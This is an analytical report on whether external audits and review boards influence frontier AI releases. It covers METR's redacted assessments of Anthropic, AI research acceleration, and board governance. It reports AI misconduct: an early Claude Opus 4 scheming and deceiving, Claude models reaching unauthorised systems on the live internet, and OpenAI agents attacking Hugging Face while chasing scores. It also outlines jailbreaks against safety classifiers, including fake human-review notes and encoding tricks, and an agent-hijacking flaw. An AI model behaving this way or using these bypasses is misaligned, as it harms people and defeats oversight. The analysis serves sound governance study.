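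The overall verdict of "about twice as fast" is close to the benchmark estimate of 1.9, but it requires more trust because METR also relied on evidence the public can't see. A reader who knows only the published figures could reasonably settle on 1.4. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Another competent team might have reached a different number from the same evidence.

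The explanation is even harder to check. To confirm that computing power didn't cause the acceleration, a reader would need records that Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. The 80% figure is METR's subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this finding almost entirely on trust, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A government would probably want to examine that analysis most, because it affects how long there is to prepare.

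Anthropic's August risk report is an example of what readers can miss. In the public version, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

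### The case for secrecy

Audit reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies' internal AI agents, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except in cases noted in the text. Research speed is harder to report publicly because the best evidence of it may come close to describing how a company trains its models.

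Anthropic generally justifies withholding information partly by the risk of misuse. This argument is strongest for dangerous details, such as the exact requests that get past a filter and produce help with a weapon. Readers can judge whether a filter works without seeing those requests, and publishing them could get somebody killed. But Anthropic gave METR a different reason for the November redactions, saying they were aimed at information that could help other developers accelerate.

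Part of that concern is commercial self-interest. A company that has paid for years of research to find a better training method doesn't want competitors to learn it from an audit report. If that happened once, the company would be less likely to let auditors in again. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was about to go public in what could be the largest share offering ever. It therefore had a lot to lose from disclosing valuable methods that month, though prospective shareholders also had good reason to want the evidence.

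There is also a safety argument for the redactions. If AI is improving too quickly, as Amodei believes, publishing ways to speed up the research would make the problem worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged after publication that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redacted details would have helped a rival. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

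Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic that its reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

### The case for public evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that safety standards need evidence that many people can examine. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. In her view, outside investigators should work more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence for and against them as they can.

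Cotra expects companies to be among the main beneficiaries of public evidence. If one company finds a better way to monitor its agents, the others need enough detail to try it on their own systems. Competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing such details privately, so they mostly learn from each other's publications, which tend to leave out the practical parts. Public evidence would also let scientists outside the companies help set standards. They stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe and have less to gain from a fast launch, so they would probably accept a slower pace for more safety.

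Her most convincing argument is that open evidence lets people evaluate the evaluators. If METR publishes its data and methods, other researchers can find its mistakes and judge whether it was too lenient with Anthropic. When it publishes only a conclusion, critics have little to judge it by except its staff's friendships.

Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible, given the limits on evaluators' time and the need to protect intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code. Readers also have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but Cotra wants to avoid making them trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions. METR's November assessment, which appeared six weeks after her essay, depends heavily on that kind of trust.

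The disagreement with Anthropic is partly about whether anyone can separate useful safety evidence from useful training secrets. This was easier in the Hugging Face case because the investigation concerned a failure no competitor would want to copy. For evidence about research speed, it may help to publish measurements and withhold methods. OpenAI did something like this in November when it released figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. Rivals can use such figures to judge how fast OpenAI is progressing without learning how to catch up.

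Giving evaluators more access won't settle the matter. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. METR can treat what it learns inside Anthropic as evidence, but everyone else has to take METR's word for it unless METR can show them what it found.

Deeper access can make the problem worse. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and was published without redactions. The November team saw far more, including some of the company's most sensitive figures, and most of its best evidence stayed secret. METR almost certainly understood Anthropic more fully in November, but it could publish a smaller share of what it knew.

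### Partial remedies

The easiest improvement is to list what the company removed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato added that none of them affected METR's conclusions. The table in the November assessment also listed redactions, and those did matter. Every contract could allow such a list, although it can't replace the missing evidence.

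Someone should also check whether each redaction is necessary. For its 2025 sabotage review, METR read the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's report and discussed the redactions in its findings. In its updated review of the automation risks in May 2026, METR noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not review whether omitting that evidence was appropriate. Evaluators are well placed to judge this because they know what the evidence shows and how much the conclusion depends on it. A company could still insist on a redaction that the evaluator thought excessive, but readers would know about the disagreement.

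In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for a time limit on the redaction process, which would stop a company from delaying a report for months. A contract could also set an expiry date for the redactions. Training figures from October 2026 will probably be worth much less to a rival by October 2027, and publishing them then would let other researchers check whether METR had judged them well. That would be too late for any decision about Anthropic's current models, but it would show how far to trust METR's next report. Details that could help someone build a weapon would need an exemption because they would still be dangerous after the expiry date.

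A full report could go to the company's board in the meantime. This would create little new risk of a leak, because the information already belongs to the company. Directors can also order changes that METR can't. The report would be most useful where managers had played down a problem. But directors answer to shareholders who want the company to grow, and the public would still have to trust someone else's account of the result.

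Governments could also read the full version. Byrne asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a reply dated 4 December, on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

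Byrne has the stronger argument. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so the risk that rivals will speed up is a reason to keep the report from the public but a much weaker reason to keep it from him. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, since every additional reader is another target and attackers have already probed METR's systems. But it could let a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room, without taking copies.

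The committee would need the adviser, because most politicians can't interpret measurements from a training run. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise and already works with Anthropic. It could read the redacted evidence and publish a short opinion on whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

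## Have external audits changed what companies release?

Companies sometimes act on external audits. Developers have rebuilt safeguards after outside testers broke them, and Anthropic has revised its risk reports while METR was reviewing them. But there is no public case of a frontier developer cancelling a release because an outside audit went badly. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models in 2026, mostly after accidents or because of their own evidence.

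### What would count as evidence

An audit can affect a release in several ways, listed here from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Blocked: the company gives up on releasing the model.
2. Delayed: the model comes out later than planned.
3. Restricted: fewer people get the model, or it can do less.
4. Safeguards changed: the company repairs or adds a protection.
5. Documents changed: the company corrects a risk report or system card.
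6. Nothing changed.

The scale measures how much the company gave up, which isn't the same as how much good the audit did. A repaired filter could prevent far more harm than a two-week delay. An audit can also rightly lead to no change. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's reasoning. This exposed many cases of cheating but also helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assumptions made METR more confident in its results. OpenAI then released the model, which doesn't count against the audit.

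It is harder to work out whether a company would have acted anyway. Suppose a company plans to launch in June, an auditor reports a weakness in May, and the launch happens in July. The auditor may have caused the delay, but the company's staff may have found the same weakness in April, or the company may not have had enough servers ready. An outsider would need to know when the company learned of the problem, who told it, whether it had already changed its plans, and what the change cost. Companies seldom publish all of this.

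A company's statement that an outsider found something it had missed is fairly good evidence, because admitting a mistake is embarrassing. It isn't perfect, because thanking outside testers also makes a company look open.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The closest case to a blocked release came in spring 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to deploy it, either publicly or internally. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived at very high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. Anthropic included the advice in the system card when it launched Opus 4 on 22 May.

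However, Apollo had tested a version that Anthropic was still training. According to the system card, Anthropic's staff had already seen much the same behaviour in early versions, which were far too willing to follow harmful instructions. They traced part of the problem to a set of training data they had accidentally left out. After further training, they judged from their own tests that the final model was much better.

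Anthropic would therefore very probably have fixed the fault without Apollo. The episode did show that an evaluator could recommend against deployment and have the company publish that recommendation in a launch document. But Apollo's recommendation applied only to the version it had tested, so readers mostly had to take Anthropic's word that the final model no longer warranted it.

### Did auditors cause the slowdowns of 2026?

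On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing down Astra, its next model, because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is the highest level of risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Eleven days later, the company announced a broader slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and, separately, the preliminary evidence about Astra. Neither was an outside audit. OpenAI later released Astra models, so the slowdown only delayed them.

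Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model testing for two weeks and that some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both pauses affected reinforcement learning.

The order of events suggests that incidents caused the pauses. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack appeared in late August, after OpenAI had announced its slowdown, and Anthropic disclosed its pause while still planning METR's review of Anthropic's incidents. METR could have given OpenAI early findings in private, so the dates don't completely rule out that it influenced OpenAI's slowdown. But Cotra, who works at METR, also describes the slowdowns as coming in the wake of the incidents.

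Pressure from employees is another possible cause of the pauses. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the incidents had prompted the letter, so they would still have led to the pauses indirectly.

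#### The incident inside a British test

Anthropic's case is more complicated because outside testers were involved in the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of events. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In both cases, the models were running without their cyber safeguards, as the testers intended.

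Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that incidents of this sort were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". A misconfigured connection could not explain the British incident, because the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list and notes that Anthropic later walked the letter back.

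By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The British result may well have made it harder to blame the setup alone, but Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards and could have reached the same diagnosis without that result.

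This is probably the best evidence that an outside evaluator contributed to a pause in 2026. But Anthropic was already dealing with three other incidents, and the institute learned about the behaviour because a test went wrong. Outside testing also created some of the danger, since the July incidents began in a third party's misconfigured environment.

#### What the investigators added

OpenAI brought in outside groups to investigate after the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Redwood Research, concluded that the agents had been trying to get a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme. If agents break rules because their training rewarded the result and ignored the method, the company should examine its training tasks, but better tasks may not help much if the agents have a long-term plan.

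Both companies also identified their training environments as a source of the problem. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert within that window. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and calls in a human. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers onto security work in April, so the summer's incidents can't have been the original reason.

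It isn't clear how much of this the investigators influenced. METR described its work on Hugging Face as a "brief independent investigation", and the companies had strong reasons to improve their monitoring whatever METR concluded. The investigations are more valuable as a second opinion on what happened, because a company has an interest in finding that the cause of an incident was simple and that it has already dealt with it.

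### Safeguards that outsiders broke

The effects of outside testing are easier to see in safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The American center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

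The center had early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released, so some of the public was using the product while it had the flaws. This counts as a change to a safeguard but not to the launch.

British testers focused on biological misuse. Starting in May 2025, they sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI made engineering changes in response to some reports and used others to train its filters.

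Anthropic says government testers examined several versions of its classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, including prototypes it had not yet deployed. The testers got past an early version by inserting false notes saying that a human had already reviewed the material. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different dangerous requests, by encoding the conversation in a form the classifiers didn't recognise. Anthropic decided that patching this method wouldn't be enough and restructured the safeguard.

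The companies surely wanted to make these repairs, and had invited the testers in for this purpose, but they couldn't repair flaws they didn't know about. Their own teams might have found the flaws eventually, as might criminals. In these cases, the evaluators contributed by finding the flaws, and nobody had to push the companies to fix them.

A company asked to delay a launch, by contrast, may fully understand the risk and still disagree about whether it justifies the cost. No published case shows an outside tester winning that kind of argument against a reluctant developer, and Anthropic's most expensive precautions are no exception. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists delaying Mythos among the steps that cost the company commercially, but presents it as Anthropic's own decision. He also mentions unusually strong biological safeguards, which he attributes partly to worrying trial results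 and partly to attempts at misuse that Anthropic had detected and blocked. Mowshowitz agrees that the precautions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

### The review of gpt-oss

A pre-release review should matter most for an open-weight model, because a company can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, it retrained them as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous they could become in biology and cybersecurity. It then asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method.

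OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives unusually exact figures. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It acted on 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent and 2 of the other 10, so it seems to have taken their priorities seriously.

The reviewers' advice led to new work as well as clearer writing. OpenAI added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, tested that skill with questions the model could not have seen, and replaced an outdated virology test. OpenAI probably wouldn't have made all these changes unprompted, because it had already designed the experiments and drafted the paper without them.

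None of this changed OpenAI's main conclusion that even the maliciously trained models fell short of its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, but did not attribute the delay to the reviewers. The review of OpenAI's evidence was good, but it had no visible effect on the decision to release. On 23 October, eleven weeks after the models came out, METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

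### Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews have had their clearest effect on Anthropic's documents. On 12 March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the report dated 11 February, and the other covered a version that Anthropic had revised during the review process and METR had received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version. Anthropic had also revised its text during METR's October 2025 review.

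The review of automation risks that followed in May was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied that the evidence was inadequate. The company relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model, but the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely, which might be dangerous too.

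METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

METR got Anthropic to prepare a revised version, but not one that satisfied it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the revision, and its summary still finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. There was little reason to withdraw the model, since METR considered it low-risk and customers were already using it. But apparently the only consequence of a bad review for Anthropic was some rewriting. A company that expects this can publish a weak safety argument and rely on its model turning out to be safe.

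#### The two reviews of the August report

Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, covered the models it had on 15 July. METR reviewed one section in October and another in November.

The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, examined the section on misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds that section around eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown and severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The section also includes Claude's review of the argument.

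Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. The company has not publicly reported changing its safeguards because of the review.

November's review had more serious implications, because METR thought it plausible that the July models, though low-risk, had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet this threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and it must be plausible that AI is responsible rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

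The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. A threshold that depends on such a small gap can't separate a safe company from a worrying one.

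Cotra went further than her colleagues' official review and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, so her conclusion is an informed reading of the public version. An auditor can check whether a company has crossed a threshold but can't stop the company from changing it. Anthropic wrote this threshold, and its August report has a section on how it had updated the threshold since the previous report.

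#### What Anthropic did next

The week METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a stronger warning than the public one in August. METR had finished its investigation by then and may have influenced the wording. But companies can be sued for misleading investors, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to want a warning whatever METR thought.

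On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the announcement came just weeks after METR's report. The timing alone does not show that the report led to the delay, although a company that has been told it may be accelerating past its own warning line ought to slow down.

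Amodei didn't attribute the delay to METR's findings. He said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted it, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." He had also been calling for a slowdown since September, before METR finished its work. METR's findings may have strengthened his case inside the company, but there is no public evidence that they changed his mind. Anthropic had also completed a record $81 billion share offering eleven days earlier, and a delay before the offering could have been much more expensive.

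This is still the best candidate for an audit that helped delay a frontier model. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing when it first considered the delay and whether METR's draft was part of the discussion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

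### Releases that outside tests barely affected

In many other cases, outsiders had little chance to affect a release. After METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, it appears to have had no special access to new models for roughly a year. By spring 2024, there was only one recent publicly known case of a developer giving a specialist evaluator access before release, when Google DeepMind gave the British institute limited access. Companies still hired outside red-teamers, but each often spent only about ten hours on a model, which is too short for a systematic evaluation.

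Sometimes the public could not tell at launch whether anyone outside the company had tested a model. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a system card. Outsiders may still have tested either model.

Short tests are a more common problem. When METR tested early versions of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, many of the failures it saw looked fixable, and performance rose substantially after a little work on the surrounding software. METR ran out of time before it could say confidently how capable the models might be. OpenAI launched o1-preview anyway. An inconclusive result like this should worry a developer, because it doesn't show that the model is below a danger threshold. But it is easy to ignore, because the evaluator hasn't found anything definite.

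Two years later, METR had more information but still little time. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, it had access to the model for ten business days. It based its opinion mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own to complement that evidence, including one of how well the model could carry out open-ended research. This may be a sensible use of ten days, but it would be a poor way to detect errors in a company's own figures.

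Other findings came too late. METR's reviews of the August report appeared 97 and 113 days after the date they covered, and Anthropic had released newer models in between. Such reviews can improve the next risk report, but they can't change what has already been released unless the company is willing to withdraw it. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

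### How much the public record leaves out

There doesn't seem to be a systematic count of outside evaluations across frontier releases or of their results. METR's list of updates is too incomplete to serve as one. For 2026, it includes the pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but not the evaluation of Mythos 5.1 that METR published in between. A useful count would cover every major release and record who tested it, for how many days, what they found before launch and what the company then changed. Developers could supply most of this on a standard page in each system card.

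Without such a count, the evidence consists mostly of cases that companies chose to reveal. Suppose outside testers find serious faults in eight models, and the developers repair four and ignore the other four. If the developers publicise only the repairs, a reader will see four faults, all repaired, and conclude that outside testing always leads to repairs, when it did so only half the time.

Secrecy can also hide cases where an audit worked. METR's exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 produced a private report for each company, and any of the companies could have changed its safeguards in response without announcing it. A cancelled release would be particularly easy to hide if the public had never heard of the model. The lack of a known case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that audits have never blocked a release, although an evaluator that had stopped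 a dangerous model would have good reason to want people to know.

In the table, "strong" means that the company or the evaluator has described a specific change, large or small, and linked it to outside work.

| Case | Grade | Evidence that outsiders caused the change |
|---|---|---|
| No public case | Blocked | None |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Delayed | None; OpenAI cited its own framework and an incident |
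| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Delayed | Weak; the Hugging Face attack came first |
| Anthropic pauses training, summer 2026 | Delayed | Moderate; one incident happened in a British test, but there were three others |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Delayed | Weak; METR's review came first, but Amodei did not cite it |
| No clear public case | Restricted | None |
| Government tests of Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Safeguards changed | Strong |
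| American test of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Safeguards changed, after launch | Strong |
| British tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Safeguards changed | Strong |
| Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Safeguards changed | Weak; Anthropic had already seen the problem |
| Review of gpt-oss, 2025 | Documents and tests changed | Strong; 11 of 22 recommendations |
| METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports, 2026 | Documents changed | Fairly strong; Anthropic revised during review |
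| METR's November review of the August 2026 report | Documents changed | Weak; investor disclosure rules could explain the new wording |
| METR's October review of the August 2026 report | Nothing known | None |
| METR's tests of GPT-5 and Mythos 5.1 | Nothing known | None |

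## How are review boards set up, and have they changed releases?

A review board can have a say in whether a company releases a model, while an auditor can only advise the company to hold it back. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. No outside audit is publicly known to have had a comparable result. But the committee's members are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and most of them also sit on the company's own board. Boards made up of outsiders have mostly had less power over releases, and companies have closed or bypassed several of them.

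### The choices in setting up a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the task into five questions: what the board should do, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions, and what resources it needs.

They list six possible duties for a board: advising the company's directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping to assess particular risks, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. Interpreting a principle such as "be socially beneficial" might take a few meetings a year, while reviewing a company's risk management takes far longer and requires expertise that most members of an ethics board lack. Whistleblowers need somebody they trust, so a board cannot fill that role if employees have never heard of it.

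The main legal choice is between an internal board of employees and an external board that is a separate legal entity. Employees know how the company works and whom to ask, but senior management can disband their board, and members who argue against a profitable product may suffer for it. An external board can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions. However, it is slower to learn what is going on, and few companies want to give outsiders that much power.

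Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, is an external board with an elaborate structure. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which the trustees manage, and that company contracts with the board's members. The members therefore don't work for Meta, although their pay comes from Meta's money.

Schuett and colleagues consider the first appointments especially important because a bad choice can end the board, and they suggest that a special committee make them. The boards in their survey had between 7 and 22 members. A large board can take more cases and represent more kinds of people, while a small one reaches agreement more easily but suffers more if one member has a conflict of interest. None of the external boards seemed to need full-time members. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, held two official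 board meetings a year and paid members $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. A member who attended both would have earned $15,000, which is decent pay for occasional advice but too little for the months of work that a serious review of a frontier model requires.

A board's voting rules can decide whether a launch is delayed. Suppose seven members of a ten-member board attend an urgent meeting and four vote for a delay. The motion passes if the rules require a majority of those present, but fails if they require a majority of all members, which is six. Notice periods can also affect the outcome. The Oversight Board's rules require at least eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting and normally two days for a remote one. Eight weeks is reasonable for a debate about content policy, but an AI company could finish testing a model and release it in that time.

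Boards also get most of their information from the company under review, which may withhold it, send it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to combine and cross-check several sources, including a few trusted employees and any outside auditors. A board with money can commission an audit itself, although a company open to an audit would usually have ordered one already.

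Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's own safety teams may work less carefully if they know a board will check their work, which would be harmful if the board has time only for a quick look. They therefore treat a board as one more layer of defence, and think most of its value depends on whether its members are able and willing to do the job.

### The four powers that matter most

A board with good members can still fail if its setup lets the company ignore it. Whether the company can do so depends largely on four of the design choices: whether the board's decisions are binding, where its funding comes from, who appoints its members, and whether it can publish.

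An advisory board that disagrees with the company has to persuade it, while a board with binding power can decide the matter itself. However, even a binding board cannot physically prevent a launch. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence for a company that defies its board is liability for breach of contract. A penalty of a few million dollars would do little to deter a developer that expects to earn billions from a model, so the size of the penalty matters as much as the promise to comply.

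A separate budget protects a review board from funding cuts after an unwelcome decision. A company that pays year by year can make such cuts without mentioning the decision. Meta reduces this problem by funding its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance. The board's budget was about $20 million in 2023.

Control over appointments lets a company weaken a board gradually. A company that picks every new member can replace difficult members with more compliant ones as their terms end, without changing the board's charter. Letting the board choose its own new members prevents this. Requiring a special majority and a serious reason to remove a member also helps, as does barring removal over how a member voted.

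The right to publish its advice matters most to a board with no other power. If an advisory board can announce that it opposed a launch, the company has to explain itself to customers, staff and journalists. If the board must keep its advice confidential, its members can only resign, and they may not be free to explain why. Publication also lets outsiders judge the board, because they otherwise can't tell whether it is preventing disasters or approving everything.

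### Four boards compared

The table covers the boards most relevant to generative AI. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose some of the company's directors.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's well-being council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent; most also direct the company | Trustees who are not company directors | Outside experts | Outside researchers and clinicians |
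| Who chooses them | The nonprofit | Anthropic chose the first; trustees elect successors | The board proposes; trustees appointed by Meta appoint | OpenAI |
| Binding power | Can halt a release | Over the choice of some directors, not over releases | Over individual posts, not over Meta's policies | None |
| Money | The company must supply reasonable resources; no known staff of its own | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | A trust that Meta funds years ahead | No separate budget announced |
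| Publication | No regular account of its decisions | No regular account of its decisions | Publishes its decisions | Advice reached the public through the press |

The Oversight Board is the most independent of the four, but its binding power covers posts, not AI models. The Trust is also separate from management. It chooses members of Anthropic's board, and its share of the seats was designed to grow to a majority. That could shape the company over years, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a particular launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. There is no public case of the Trust delaying a release or requesting an outside review of the August risk report.

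The well-being council's members are outsiders, but OpenAI appoints them and decides whether to act on their advice. The Safety and Security Committee has by far the most direct power over releases and the closest ties to the company.

### How OpenAI's committee got its power

The committee began with much less independence than it has now. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, its four leading members were all directors. One was Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee decisions he was responsible for. The committee's job was to recommend safety measures to the full board within 90 days.

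In September 2024, OpenAI reorganized its Safety and Security Committee without chief executive Sam Altman, calling it an "independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. Company leaders were to brief them on the safety tests for major releases. All four members were OpenAI directors, so "independent" meant independent of management.

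The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the change and wanted commitments from OpenAI before they would allow it. According to Fortune (2025), the main commitment was to put safety before financial considerations.

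The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is unusually specific about the committee:

- It belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not to the company.
- A contract between the two gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.
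- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors and the committee must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

The third provision is valuable because written thresholds can miss risks. If a model passes every test in the safety framework but still worries the people who have to approve it, the committee can act on that worry under the memorandum without first proving that the model crossed a threshold.

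OpenAI must also notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. This makes the committee much harder to abolish quietly than an ordinary advisory board. The memorandum does not expressly let the attorney general veto such a change, so the protection comes mostly from the advance notice and how the state might respond to it.

The biggest weakness is the overlap between the two boards. According to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board: Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Any other member of the committee is therefore also a director of the company whose launches the committee can stop. A rule that these members must ignore shareholders' interests is better than no rule, but they are still responsible for those interests when they serve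 on the company's board.

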